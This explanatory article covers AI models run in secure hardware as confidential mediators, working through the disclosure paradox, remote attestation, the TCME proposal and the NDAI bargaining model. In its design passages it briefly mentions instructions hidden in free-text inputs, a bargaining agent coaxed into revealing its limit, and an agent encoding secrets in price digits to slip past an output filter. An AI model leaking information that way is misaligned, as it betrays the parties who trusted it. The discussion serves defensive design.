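# AI models in secure hardware as confidential mediators

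## What problem is a confidential mediator meant to solve?

A confidential mediator is a person, protocol or program that receives secrets from two or more parties and reveals to them only the kind of result they agreed on beforehand. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed using an AI model as the mediator. The model would run inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and isolated even from the machine's owner. It would read the secrets, release the agreed result and keep nothing. The proposals apply a familiar idea from cryptography, the trusted third party, to an old problem in the economics of information.

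Suppose an engineer has found a cheap way to harden turbine blades, and an investor has a company that makes turbines. Both would gain from a deal, because the method would earn far more in the company's factories than in the engineer's workshop. But the investor will not put money into a method that nobody has explained, and the engineer will not explain it first, because the investor's company could then use it without paying. Both are being reasonable, yet they fail to make a deal.

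### Why the inventor stays silent

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the standard account of this problem for markets in information, now known as the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow added that the problem would not arise if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information, but he doubted that law could ever fully provide those rights. Using information productively reveals part of it, employees carry it to other firms, and there is no sharp boundary between one item of information and a similar one. Arrow also saw a benefit in this leakage, because copying information costs next to nothing and existing knowledge therefore does the most good when everybody has it.

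*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces the paradox to the economist Richard Nelson as well. Nelson's 1959 paper addresses a related but different problem. Private firms do too little basic research because a firm that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) described both early papers as analyzing research largely in terms of market failure.

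A small model by Stephenson and colleagues shows why the engineer stays silent. In it, ω is the value of the idea with the investor's backing, and α₀ is the fraction of that value the engineer could realise alone. The engineer discloses a portion ω̂. If the investor pays a price P for it, the engineer ends up with P + α₀(ω − ω̂) and the investor with ω̂ − P. If the investor uses it without paying, which economists call expropriation, the engineer has only α₀(ω − ω̂) and the investor has all of ω̂. For example, if the hardening method is worth $10 million with the investor and $4 million without, then ω is $10 million and α₀ is 0.4.

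| What happens | Engineer | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer says nothing | $4m | $0 |
| Engineer explains everything, investor pays $7m | $7m | $3m |
| Engineer explains everything, investor uses it unpaid | $0 | $10m |
| Engineer explains half, investor uses it unpaid | $2m | $5m |

After a full explanation, the investor can make $3 million by paying the engineer or $10 million without paying. The engineer foresees that the investor will not pay, so explaining would bring nothing, while staying silent is worth $4 million. Explaining only part of the idea does not help, because every dollar's worth of disclosure costs the engineer 40 cents and brings in no payment. They therefore make no deal and lose a possible gain of $6 million.

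The investor might buy the idea without seeing it. Arrow considered a buyer who does this and pays what information of that kind has been worth on average. But Anton and Yao (2005) note in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* that people with worthless ideas can enter such a market freely, and that payments become small when there are many of them.

Disclosure is also irreversible. Stephenson and colleagues cite John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let ships find their longitude. He waited some forty years for the promised reward while officials kept changing the conditions, and once he had disclosed the design, he could no longer threaten to withhold it.

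The model deliberately assumes conditions that are hard on the seller, with a single buyer, no courts and no reputations to lose. A seller has some leverage if there are other buyers, courts or reputations at stake.

### The older remedies

A patent supplies the property right that Arrow had in mind, but the inventor must publish to get it, which helps competitors design around the invention. Many ideas are only partly patentable. In Anton and Yao's biotechnology example, a patent may cover a host cell but leave the accompanying process technology unprotected. *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) cites survey evidence that firms in most industries rate secrecy above patents as a way to keep the returns on their work.

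A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) keeps the idea unpublished and gives the seller a right to sue. To win, the seller must show who knew what and when, and that the buyer used the disclosed knowledge. That is hard if the buyer's own engineers were already working on the same thing. Buyers, in turn, worry that signing exposes them to a lawsuit over something they developed themselves. Of 243 corporations in a 1996 survey that Anton and Yao cite, nearly half would not examine an unsolicited idea until the inventor had waived confidentiality.

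Inventors with good ideas may agree to talks without a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In Anton and Yao's 2008 model, an NDA puts an expected penalty on any buyer who joins the talks and later succeeds without a licence, even if that buyer copied nothing, so some buyers stay away. A seller with a strong idea may gain more from having several bidders than from the right to sue, and so gives up that right. A seller with a weak idea then does the same to avoid frightening bidders off. Venture capitalists mostly refuse NDAs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Should you require a signed NDA from a potential VC investor?* explains that they read hundreds of business plans a year and that signing could stop them from investing in similar companies.

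Some inventors can do without legal protection. In *Expropriation and Inventions*, Anton and Yao (1994) model an inventor who tells one firm everything for free and negotiates afterwards. By the table above, this inventor would end up with nothing, but a rival firm changes the result. The informed firm stands to earn monopoly profits only while the rival lacks the invention, and the inventor can threaten to tell the rival. The threat is credible because, if the informed firm offers less than roughly the profit a firm would make with one competitor, the inventor and the rival can strike a bargain that benefits them both. So the informed firm pays, and even an inventor with little money can expect a sizable share of the invention's value. Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model. It requires two competing buyers, and profits that a court can observe and a contract can refer to. It also leaves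 the whole secret with a buyer permanently, so it doesn't help an inventor who wants the secret back if the talks fail.

An inventor can also disclose only part of an idea, an approach that the economists Bhattacharya and Ritter pioneered in 1983 for firms raising capital. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), the seller reveals part of the idea to two buyers, who may use that part freely, and stakes money that is lost if the product earns nothing. Buyers infer the quality of the whole idea from the part and the stake, and bid for the rest. The equations in Anton and Yao's 2005 paper, applied to an idea with no patentable part, give the seller a payoff of L(θ/α − 1), where L is the most that the seller can stake, θ is a buyer's chance of developing the product with the seller's full idea, and α is a buyer's chance of developing it on their own.

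Suppose each of two buyers has a 20% chance of succeeding alone, the idea raises that chance to 60%, being the only firm to succeed is worth $100 million, and the engineer can stake $1 million. The engineer then has to give away enough know-how to bring both buyers to 58%, and sells the know-how that adds the last two percentage points for $2 million. If the buyers had known from the start what the idea was worth, their bidding would have brought the engineer $40 million. The method works best for people who are already rich, because an engineer with nothing to stake has to disclose the whole idea and earns nothing.

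The remaining option is a human go-between. Anton and Yao observe that a venture capitalist can judge an idea and has less reason to steal it than a manufacturer has. But a go-between may still misuse a confidence. The cases of misuse that Anton and Yao collected in 2008 include a finding that the accountants KPMG Peat Marwick had breached their duty to a client by using its information to set up a competitor. Even an honest go-between learns how to harden turbine blades and cannot forget it when the next client asks.

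### Evidence that deals fail

Deals that never happened leave few records. The best-known attempt to detect them concerns corporate venture capital, which is investment by established companies in start-ups. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined 1,646 start-ups that received funding during the 1990s. Where the law protected intellectual property weakly, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up if the invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to do so.

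Fear of imitation explains why the effect reverses between the two regimes. If corporations merely liked or disliked ventures close to their own business, one would expect the effect to run in the same direction under both. However, the study infers that fear from the pattern of deals. Stephenson and colleagues describe the start-ups as seeking funding, but all of them had received it. The data therefore show that inventors and certain investors failed to pair up, but not how many inventors found no funding or never asked for it.

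### The same structure outside sales

The problem can also arise without an invention. In a proposed merger, the highest bidder is often a competitor, who needs the target's confidential figures to decide what to offer and would profit from them even if the merger fell through. Anton and Yao treat this as an example of the same problem.

In settlement talks, each side risks its bargaining position. Suppose a plaintiff would accept anything above $300,000 and the defendant would pay anything up to $500,000. They ought to settle, but whichever side reveals its limit first will probably get a settlement close to it. Two rival research groups may want to know whether they are running the same experiment, but neither can ask without describing its own. A regulator may want to know whether a company's product breaks a rule. The company does not want inspectors reading its trade secrets, and the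 regulator does not want to publish a test that the company could design around.

In all of these cases, the useful answer is short (yes, no, or a price), but the material needed to reach it is long and sensitive. Each side would accept the answer but cannot accept the other side reading the material.

### The trusted third party

Cryptographers model this situation with a trusted third party that receives everyone's secrets in private, works out the agreed result, announces it and reveals nothing else. They call the imaginary, perfectly honest version of this party the ideal functionality, and they judge protocols against it. A protocol is secure if someone who cheats can learn and do no more under it than they could with the ideal functionality.

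In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a blog post of March 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier imagines that Alice and Bob want to know who earns more without telling each other their incomes. They whisper the figures to a third person, who announces the answer but now knows both incomes. Cryptographic protocols can replace that person when the task is to compare two numbers. Schneier is interested in questions that are harder to write down as a calculation, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Alice and Bob could choose an AI model that both trust, test it for as long as they like, give it the two plans, take the answer and then delete the model. Schneier wrote the post in response to the Trusted Capable Model Environment, a proposal from Shumailov and colleagues that would give a capable model this role under strict controls on what goes in and out.

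Readers of the post raised two objections. One pointed out that comparing incomes takes only a trivial program, with no AI. That is correct, and a model is more useful for questions that require reading and judgement. Another asked how anyone would know that the deletion had really happened. Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction". Models that can read a business plan are now common, so the main remaining problem is verifying deletion, which the proposals use hardware to address.

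### Basic concepts

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to protect a program from the computer it runs on. Normally, whoever controls a computer's operating system can read the data its programs are using. An enclave keeps its code and data out of reach, and *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes this protection as holding even when the operating system is compromised or the host is malicious. Intel, AMD and ARM have each developed a version of this technology. Nvidia's Hopper chips extend it to the graphics processors that run large models, with a slowdown that Schlegel and Sun put at under 7%. Researchers have broken into enclaves, often through side channels, which leak information through the way a computation runs, such as how long it takes.

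Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which program an enclave is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The engineer and the investor each compare that fingerprint with the one they agreed on, and send their secrets only if the two match, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The fingerprint can cover the AI model as well as the code around it. Attestation does not show whether the program is any good.

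A stateless model keeps nothing from one session to the next. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers fixed during training, and reading a document does not change them. The document is present only in the context, the text the model is working on at that moment. Once the context is cleared, the model starts again as if it had never seen the document, which no human go-between can do. However, the software around the model may write logs, save conversations for later sessions or keep them for future training. An operator's promise of statelessness is therefore a claim about the entire system, and Schlegel and Sun note that a computational agent could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it.

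Secure multiparty computation (MPC), first envisioned by the computer scientist Andrew Yao (not the economist Dennis Yao of the disclosure models) in the early 1980s, removes the third party. The parties exchange messages under a cryptographic protocol and compute the result together, without anyone seeing all the inputs. In *Raziel*, Cerezo Sánchez (2020) names two conditions that such protocols usually aim to meet. Input privacy means that the parties can learn about one another's inputs only what they can infer from the output. Correctness means that a cheating party cannot force a wrong result on the honest ones. Input privacy does not cover what the output itself reveals. If Alice earns $100,000 and the output shows that Bob earns less, she knows that his income is below $100,000, and no protocol could give her that output while hiding this from her.

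## How would an AI mediator inside secure hardware work, step by step?

Suppose the engineer and the investor want to know whether the hardening method would pay for itself in the investor's factories within two years. The answer depends on the method, which the engineer will not reveal, and on the factories' production costs, which the investor will not reveal. They decide to let a model read both and tell them yes or no.

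Most of the steps come from two sources. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the parties must agree on and what the model may do. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, covers the engineering needed to run a model inside an enclave.

### One session from start to finish

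The parties first agree on a model, a prompt, a format for the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. For the engineer and the investor, the prompt would contain the question about the two years, the inputs would be a description of the method and a table of costs, and the only permitted outputs would be "yes" and "no". Agreeing on this in advance prevents either side from asking a broader question once the secrets are in the machine. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) describes a protocol for confidential contracts in which buyer and seller each sign a hash of the contract, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The engineer and the investor could sign a hash of their terms in the same way, so neither could later claim to have approved a different prompt.

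The engineer and the investor also need a program to load the model, insert the secrets into the prompt and handle the output, and both should be able to read its source code. Whoever compiles the source code into the binary file that runs could still add a line that copies the secrets elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one remedy, a reproducible build, which always produces the same binary from the same source. Each party can then compile the program and compare the results.

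Next the host, the company that owns the computer, starts the program in an enclave. As the software loads, the hardware hashes each layer, from the boot code up to the program, and these hashes make up the enclave's measurement. If the prompt and the output rules are part of the program, changing them changes the measurement. The loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works with any model, so its measurement does not show which model's weights it has loaded. A mediator's program would therefore have to contain a hash of the agreed weights and stop if the file it received did not match. The hardware must also switch off debugging tools, which the host could use to pause the program and read its memory.

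Each party now checks the enclave from its own computer. The engineer sends the enclave a nonce, a random number never used before, and gets back a signed document. The document contains the measurement m, the nonce r, a public key k that the enclave has just generated, and the hardware's signature over (m, r, k).

The engineer checks the signature, so the host cannot forge the document. The engineer also compares m with the measurement of the program compiled at home, so the host cannot run a different one. The value r must match the nonce that the engineer has just sent, or the host could run a tampered program today and answer with a genuine document from last week. Because the signature also covers k, the host cannot substitute its own key and read the messages. The investor makes the same checks with another nonce. Attestation identifies the program, not the person communicating with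 it, so the agreed terms should also include each party's public key. Otherwise, a stranger could pose as the investor and submit invented costs.

Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service in which the customer's software requests the signed document with a fresh nonce and verifies it locally, so the customer does not have to take Phala's word for it. The graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model is a separate chip and needs attestation too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fuses into each GPU during manufacture, and a service that checks the GPU's report together with the measurements of the main processor's enclave.

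The engineer and the investor send their secrets, encrypted with k, only after these checks. The private key that can decrypt them exists only inside the enclave, so the host relays the messages but cannot read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe another arrangement, in which the provider decrypts incoming messages and forwards them to the enclave. That can protect a model's weights, but here it would reveal the hardening method to the provider.

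Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both inputs and checks that they fit the agreed format, which limits what a party can submit. An input of whole numbers can't hide instructions to the model, but free text, which the engineer needs here, easily can. The secrets then have to move from the main processor to the GPU. Some GPUs can receive them encrypted. With other GPUs, the data crosses unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a setup "is not airtight".

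The model's answer goes to a filter made of ordinary code. Shumailov and colleagues suggest running the filter in its own enclave and defining the permitted outputs as a formal language, which is an exact rule for which strings of characters are allowed. If the model writes out part of the hardening recipe, the filter blocks it. The parties have to decide what they will see when this happens, because an error message is a third possible output and can also reveal information.

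The program then encrypts the answer for each party and signs it, so the host can neither read it nor change a no to a yes. Liu and Green's protocol also ties payment to the result. An enclave computes how far the seller has complied with the contract, and code on a blockchain splits the money accordingly. If the compliance ratio is 0.8 on a $10,000 contract, the seller receives $8,000 and the buyer gets $2,000 back. Their enclave runs contract terms that software tools have translated into code, and it uses no AI model to make judgments.

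Finally, the program erases both secrets, the model's working memory and the private key. Without that key, any encrypted messages the host has recorded are useless unless someone breaks the encryption years later. One reader of Schneier's post worried that nobody can watch the data disappear. Instead, the parties read the program beforehand to check that it erases the data and never saves it, and rely on the attestation to show that the enclave is running that program. GPU memory complicates this because, as Shumailov and colleagues noted, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so operators had to resort to burdensome measures such as switching the power off and on.

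### The Trusted Capable Model Environment

Shumailov and colleagues call their version of the mediator a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). They describe its task in the terms of multiparty computation. Parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want the output y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) of a function F they have agreed on. As in multiparty computation, the goals are to compute y correctly and keep the inputs private.

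The parties give their data to a model that can compute F accurately and quickly enough for them, instead of exchanging messages to work out y. The simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which Alice and Bob compare their fortunes rather than their salaries. They agree on Gemma, an open model from Google, and on a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They also agree that A and B must be 32-bit integers and that no other words may leave the environment. So 64 bits of private data go in and one bit comes out. Shumailov and colleagues consider this an unlikely use for a TCME, because cryptography already solves the problem efficiently.

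The proposal requires three properties. The first is statelessness, which means the model keeps no memory of earlier sessions. This prevents it from revealing one client's secrets to another or treating people differently because of earlier dealings, but it also means the model cannot detect repeated queries. If Bob agreed to repeat the session, Alice could enter a different figure each time and work out his exact fortune within 32 rounds. The parties or the surrounding program therefore have to limit the number of sessions.

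Explicit information flow control means that the parties decide before the session how data may enter and leave. They must also be able to verify that the environment is using the right model, prompt and constraints. In the turbine session, attestation lets them verify this, and the output filter restricts what data may leave.

The last requirement is a model that can do the task and behaves as all the parties expect. This requirement is the hardest to check, since attestation does not test a model's judgement. A model from 2024 did badly when Shumailov and colleagues had it check graph colourings.

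The paper describes all three properties as only partly achievable so far. It also assumes that the environment is secure, that nobody can tamper with the flow controls, and that someone has vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. It is therefore closer to a specification than to evidence that any real system meets it. The paper also acknowledges that human language is often too imprecise to express a task as a function F. A mediator could come close to calculating whether a method would pay for itself within two years, but it would have to judge whether two research projects compete, and there is no exact F against which to check that judgement.

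Most of the uses they have in mind are of that looser kind:

| Parties | What the model reads | What it decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival research groups | Each group's list of current projects | Whether the groups are competing | Yes or no |
| Regulator and business | The business's code and database | Whether it stores private user data in a dangerous way | Yes or no |
| Landlord and business tenant | The day's camera recordings | Whether the premises have suffered severe damage | An alert, only if they have |
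| Software user and provider | The provider's private code | Whether the code violates the user's stated concerns | A finding that becomes part of the attestation |

Research groups have no fixed format for describing their work, so one may name a broad topic while another describes a single experiment. A language model can compare such descriptions more easily than multiparty computation can. Senior researchers used to make these comparisons by talking to one another, but Shumailov and colleagues think that fields such as machine learning now grow too fast for that.

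In the audit, the regulator and the business agree on the prompt, and the model can read the systems but not change them. The regulator learns from a "yes" that a problem exists but not where it is, so the two sides would still need a procedure for what happens next. The landlord example shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Shumailov and colleagues describe the trigger as significant damage in one place and severe damage in another. A real landlord and tenant would have to choose one, because the prompt functions like a clause in the lease.

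### Why a TCME is not the same as an enclave

An enclave protects a program from outsiders but does not restrict what the program does with the data. It will run any code loaded into it, including a chatbot that saves every conversation. A TCME adds restrictions by running one particular model with a fixed prompt, limited inputs and outputs, and no memory.

Shumailov and colleagues expect people to build TCMEs inside enclaves for now, but they also imagine a device that needs no enclave. Its makers would build an open model into hardware, and the parties would X-ray the device and compare the image with the blueprints. Its memory would lose its contents when the power went off, a metal cage would stop signals from getting out, and it could answer only with a number from 1 to 10. The device would require less trust than an enclave in one respect, because it could run only the agreed model.

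Users of an enclave trust code that a patient expert can check line by line, but users of a TCME must also trust a model whose behaviour nobody can check that way. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that they are replacing one trusted third party with another, but they think the new one deserves more trust because it retains no data and its output is tightly limited. These features do seem to make it better at protecting confidentiality, but they don't make its answers more accurate. A TCME inside an enclave also has the enclave's weaknesses, including those that researchers have already exploited.

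### One neutral model or two partisan agents

In the turbine session, one model served both sides. The NDAI agreement, which Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions, instead puts two AI agents in the enclave, one bargaining for the buyer and one for the seller. If they make no deal, the enclave deletes everything.

Both principals must accept that a neutral model is fair and competent. They approve a single prompt, and neither gives the model private instructions. This arrangement suits questions that nobody should bargain over, such as whether a company has broken a rule.

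With partisan agents, each principal chooses an agent and privately tells it what to aim for, such as the lowest acceptable price. Those instructions can enter the enclave encrypted. Neither principal has to believe that the other side's agent is fair, but each needs an agent that is loyal, bargains well and does not let the other agent talk it into revealing its limit. In the lawsuit with limits of $300,000 and $500,000, a neutral model could apply a rule that both sides had approved, such as splitting the difference at $400,000. Two partisan agents would haggle over the same range, and the side with the better agent would probably get the better settlement.

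Partisan agents also make leaks more likely, because each one, unlike a neutral model, works for someone who would profit from learning the other side's secret. The filter has to let more through, since a deal needs at least a price. An agent could hide information in the last digits of a price like $7,013,522, so the parties might permit only round numbers.

Shumailov and colleagues describe an intermediate design for the research groups, in which several models run in a shared enclave, load the groups' encrypted knowledge bases and confer until they agree on an answer or stop without one. Third parties that the groups trust supply the models, which look for a shared answer rather than bargain.

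### Closed models and the choice of host

The engineer and the investor can download an open-weight model, test it and compute its hash. But many of the most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that building a TCME on enclaves restricts users to open models and open-source infrastructure, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or impossible.

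An enclave can run a closed model without exposing its weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) presents enclaves as a way to protect both the user's data and the developer's model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights arrive encrypted, and the enclave sends its attestation to a key server, which releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches the approved program. The developer then knows that only this program can read the weights, and the parties know that it will not copy their secrets. A published hash of the weights could also show that the model used in the session was the one the parties had tested. They still could not inspect it for a hidden tendency to favour one side, which would matter most if the developer had an interest in the deal.

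A public model could examine the provider's private code inside the enclave, which is the purpose of the code auditor in the table. Shumailov and colleagues say that this check would give only a "soft guarantee". It would also work better for code than for weights, because a language model cannot read billions of numbers as it reads a program. But anyone can download an open model and experiment in private until they find an input that misleads it. For example, an engineer with a mediocre method could keep revising its description until the model approved the method.

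Somebody also has to own the machine, but Shumailov and colleagues note that no standard exists for who should run a TCME. They suggest a neutral host under a contract that covers data handling and disputes. In principle, who hosts the machine should not affect confidentiality, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model assumes the attacker can control everything outside the enclave. But they list physical attacks among the remaining risks, and the host has physical access to the machine. A host can also interrupt the session, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the protection it describes does not cover attacks on availability. An investor who hosted the machine could wait for the answer and then block the engineer's copy, which is a good reason for neither party to be the host.

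### What developers could build on

The hardware is now fast enough to run an AI mediator. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal inference speed with confidential computing switched on. The feature works across as many as eight GPUs connected by encrypted links, so a mediator can use a model too large for a single GPU.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was developing in June 2025. A small trusted loader decrypts data and passes it to the chips that run the model, while most of the other inference software handles only encrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. A separate server still decrypts each request to prepare it for the model. Because not all AI chips fully supported confidential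 computing, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security. The company described the work as early research and did not promise a product.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has been running since 2024 and handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. The core requirements include stateless computation and a ban on privileged access to running machines. Apple says it will publish all the binaries for outsiders to inspect, and it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware in the system. For the components most able to leak data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key should not be enough to fake it. These protections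 go beyond those of an ordinary enclave, though Apple planned to phase in the complete set over a summer preview.

In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) announced a similar service for Google's Gemini models. According to Google's technical brief, servers join the system only after passing attestation, and trust then extends from one server to the next. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential inference, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify. Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented a comparable TikTok project, Private Verifiable Compute, which aims to let users check its privacy.

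OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted the next day, in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design.

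These services all protect a customer from the provider, but a mediator's two customers also need protection from each other. A developer would therefore have to add the jointly approved prompt, the output filter and a way for both sides to check them. Record-keeping is a particular difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for businesses using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A mediator that used either model on those terms would not be stateless.

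OpenAI was testing an alternative, close to an output constraint, in which automated systems look for misuse and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or responses. Anthropic announced its own change in September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the data would sit in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. That largely solves the problem for a single business. In the turbine session, however, an investor who owned the account would end up with a copy of the hardening method.

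## Can an inventor sell an idea this way without giving it away?

A yes or no would only tell the investor whether the hardening method pays for itself. In a sale, the investor must end up with the method and the engineer with the money if they agree, and the investor must end up with nothing if they don't. The NDAI agreement is a design for such a sale, described in *NDAI Agreements*, a paper that Matt Stephenson and colleagues posted in February 2025. Stephenson and Xyn Sun were at Pantera Capital, an investment firm that specialises in blockchain companies; Andrew Miller was at Teleport and Flashbots; Bhargav Annem was at Caltech; and Rohan Parikh was at the AI developer Nous Research and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The paper is a work of economic theory that proves a result about idealised agents and reports no experiment.

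### The bargain without an enclave

The earlier figures for the turbine method come from a model in which an idea is worth ω with the buyer's backing, and the seller could realise a fraction α₀ of that value alone. The seller discloses a part ω̂ and keeps the rest to develop alone. In the full version of the model, ω is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where one unit could stand for $10 million. The seller knows ω, but the buyer knows only the range and will not invest without seeing something. The fraction α₀ is above 0 and at most 1. If it were 1, the seller would do as well alone as with the buyer, so the two would have no reason to trade.

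Without an enclave, the seller discloses nothing for fear that the buyer will use the idea without paying. The seller gets α₀ω, the buyer gets 0, and the additional (1 − α₀)ω that a deal would have created is lost.

### The five steps

Stephenson and colleagues let each party hand its decisions to an agent, which they define as a program that takes in that party's private information and the other agent's messages and returns an action. The sale then has five steps.

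1. The seller learns ω. The buyer does not.
2. Each party decides whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the bargain without an enclave.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget P̄, the most that the agent may spend. The seller gives its agent the idea, or as much of it as the hardware can safely hold.
4. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two work out how to split its value. The buyer's agent offers a price within its budget or leaves. The seller's agent checks that the price matches the split, and accepts or leaves.
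5. If both accept, the buyer receives the idea and the seller receives the price. If either leaves, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

Arrow's buyer needs to see an idea before paying for it. Here, the buyer's agent sees it instead. The idea leaves the enclave only as part of a completed sale, so the buyer can't take it without paying.

Step 3 uses the security limit Φ, the largest value that the hardware arrangement can protect before a breach becomes profitable. If an idea is worth more than Φ, the seller keeps the excess out of the machine.

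### How the agents split the value

The agents use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It picks the split that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible, where each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. For the disclosed part, the seller's fallback is α₀ω̂ and the buyer's is 0. If u_S and u_B are what the two sides receive, the agents maximise

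(u_S − α₀ω̂) × (u_B − 0), where u_S + u_B = ω̂.

The two factors always add up to (1 − α₀)ω̂, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains (1 − α₀)ω̂/2. The seller receives the fallback plus that gain, so the price is

P = α₀ω̂ + (1 − α₀)ω̂/2 = θω̂, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

θ is the seller's share. For the engineer whose method was worth $10 million with the investor and $4 million without, α₀ is 0.4, θ is 0.7 and the price is $7 million. That is the same price the investor had every reason not to pay when the engineer explained the method in person.

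The enclave also reverses the seller's incentive to hold back. The seller's total is now θω̂ + α₀(ω − ω̂), so each additional unit disclosed raises it by θ − α₀, or (1 − α₀)/2. With α₀ at 0.4, disclosing another dollar's worth of the idea earns the engineer 30 cents, whereas without the enclave it cost 40 cents. The seller therefore discloses everything, up to Φ.

The main result, Theorem 1, combines these steps. If ω is no larger than Φ and the agents serve their principals perfectly, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure at the price θω, and both parties strictly prefer it to having no enclave.

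"Only" is slightly too strong. If each party expects the other to refuse in step 2, neither gains by sending an agent, so staying away is also an equilibrium. This matters more in practice than in the model, where joining is free and nobody loses by it. A real enclave takes money and effort to set up, and participants in new trading systems often wait for others to join first. Stephenson and colleagues list institutional inertia, mistrust of black-box agents and high costs as reasons adoption might be slow.

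### A worked example

Suppose α₀ is 0.2 and ω is 0.8, so θ is 0.6. If one unit is $10 million, the idea is worth $8 million with the buyer's backing and $1.6 million without it.

| | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Enclave that can protect the whole idea | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Enclave with a security limit of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

With full protection, the price is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the buyer keeps the other 0.32. Each side is 0.32 better off than before.

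With a limit of 0.5, the seller discloses only 0.5 worth of the idea, and the buyer pays 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for it. The seller earns another 0.06 by developing the remaining 0.3 alone. Weak hardware therefore makes the deal smaller but doesn't prevent it.

That last row depends on dividing the idea into pieces whose values add up. A seller can do this with a dataset or a collection of software flaws. But a hardening recipe with one temperature missing may be worth nothing, and then its owner must either risk the whole secret in hardware that cannot protect it or forgo the deal.

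The agents also need to know α₀ to work out the split, and the model assumes they do. A real seller would want to exaggerate it. By claiming that α₀ is 0.6, the seller in the example would raise θ to 0.8 and the price from 0.48 to 0.64. The enclave doesn't prevent this unless the buyer's agent can examine evidence of what the seller could do alone.

### Enforcement before, during and after disclosure

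Stephenson and colleagues classify protections for an idea by when they take effect. An inventor who stays silent prevents theft before disclosure but loses the deal. Patents, non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law take effect after disclosure, and in principle the inventor would have to monitor every possible use of the idea. Strict enforcement also sometimes punishes people who did nothing wrong. Stephenson and colleagues point to patent trolls, firms that make money by suing over patents, which discourage innovation.

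An enclave works during disclosure. Nobody can take a copy away before there is an agreement, so there is no misuse to discover later.

This arrangement should appeal to buyers as well as sellers, because it eases the fear of lawsuits that leads many companies to reject outside ideas. If a company's agent examines an idea and leaves without a deal, the company never receives the idea, which gives it a good defense against a charge of copying. In the NDAI model, the closest thing to wrongful punishment is an agent that pays too much, which harms only the party it represents.

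The enclave's protection ends when the sale goes through. The buyer then knows the idea and could pass it on, and the seller could sell it again to a rival. Preventing either still requires a contract or patent, and Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves may complement legal tools as well as replace them. Their advice to governments includes certifying secure hardware, subsidising shared facilities, and clarifying who is liable when an agent misbehaves or data leaks.

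### When the agents make mistakes

Theorem 1 requires agents that never make mistakes. To relax this requirement, Stephenson and colleagues add a budget that caps what the buyer's agent can spend and an acceptance threshold that makes the seller's agent reject any price below θω.

They then suppose that the buyer's agent means to offer θω but actually offers θω + e, where e is a random error equally likely to fall anywhere between −E and E. If e is negative, the seller's agent rejects the offer and there is no deal. If e is positive, the buyer overpays, but the total payment can't exceed the budget. The seller's agent can also fail to convey part of the idea. That makes the deal smaller, but the seller still does better than with no enclave, so the analysis concentrates on the buyer.

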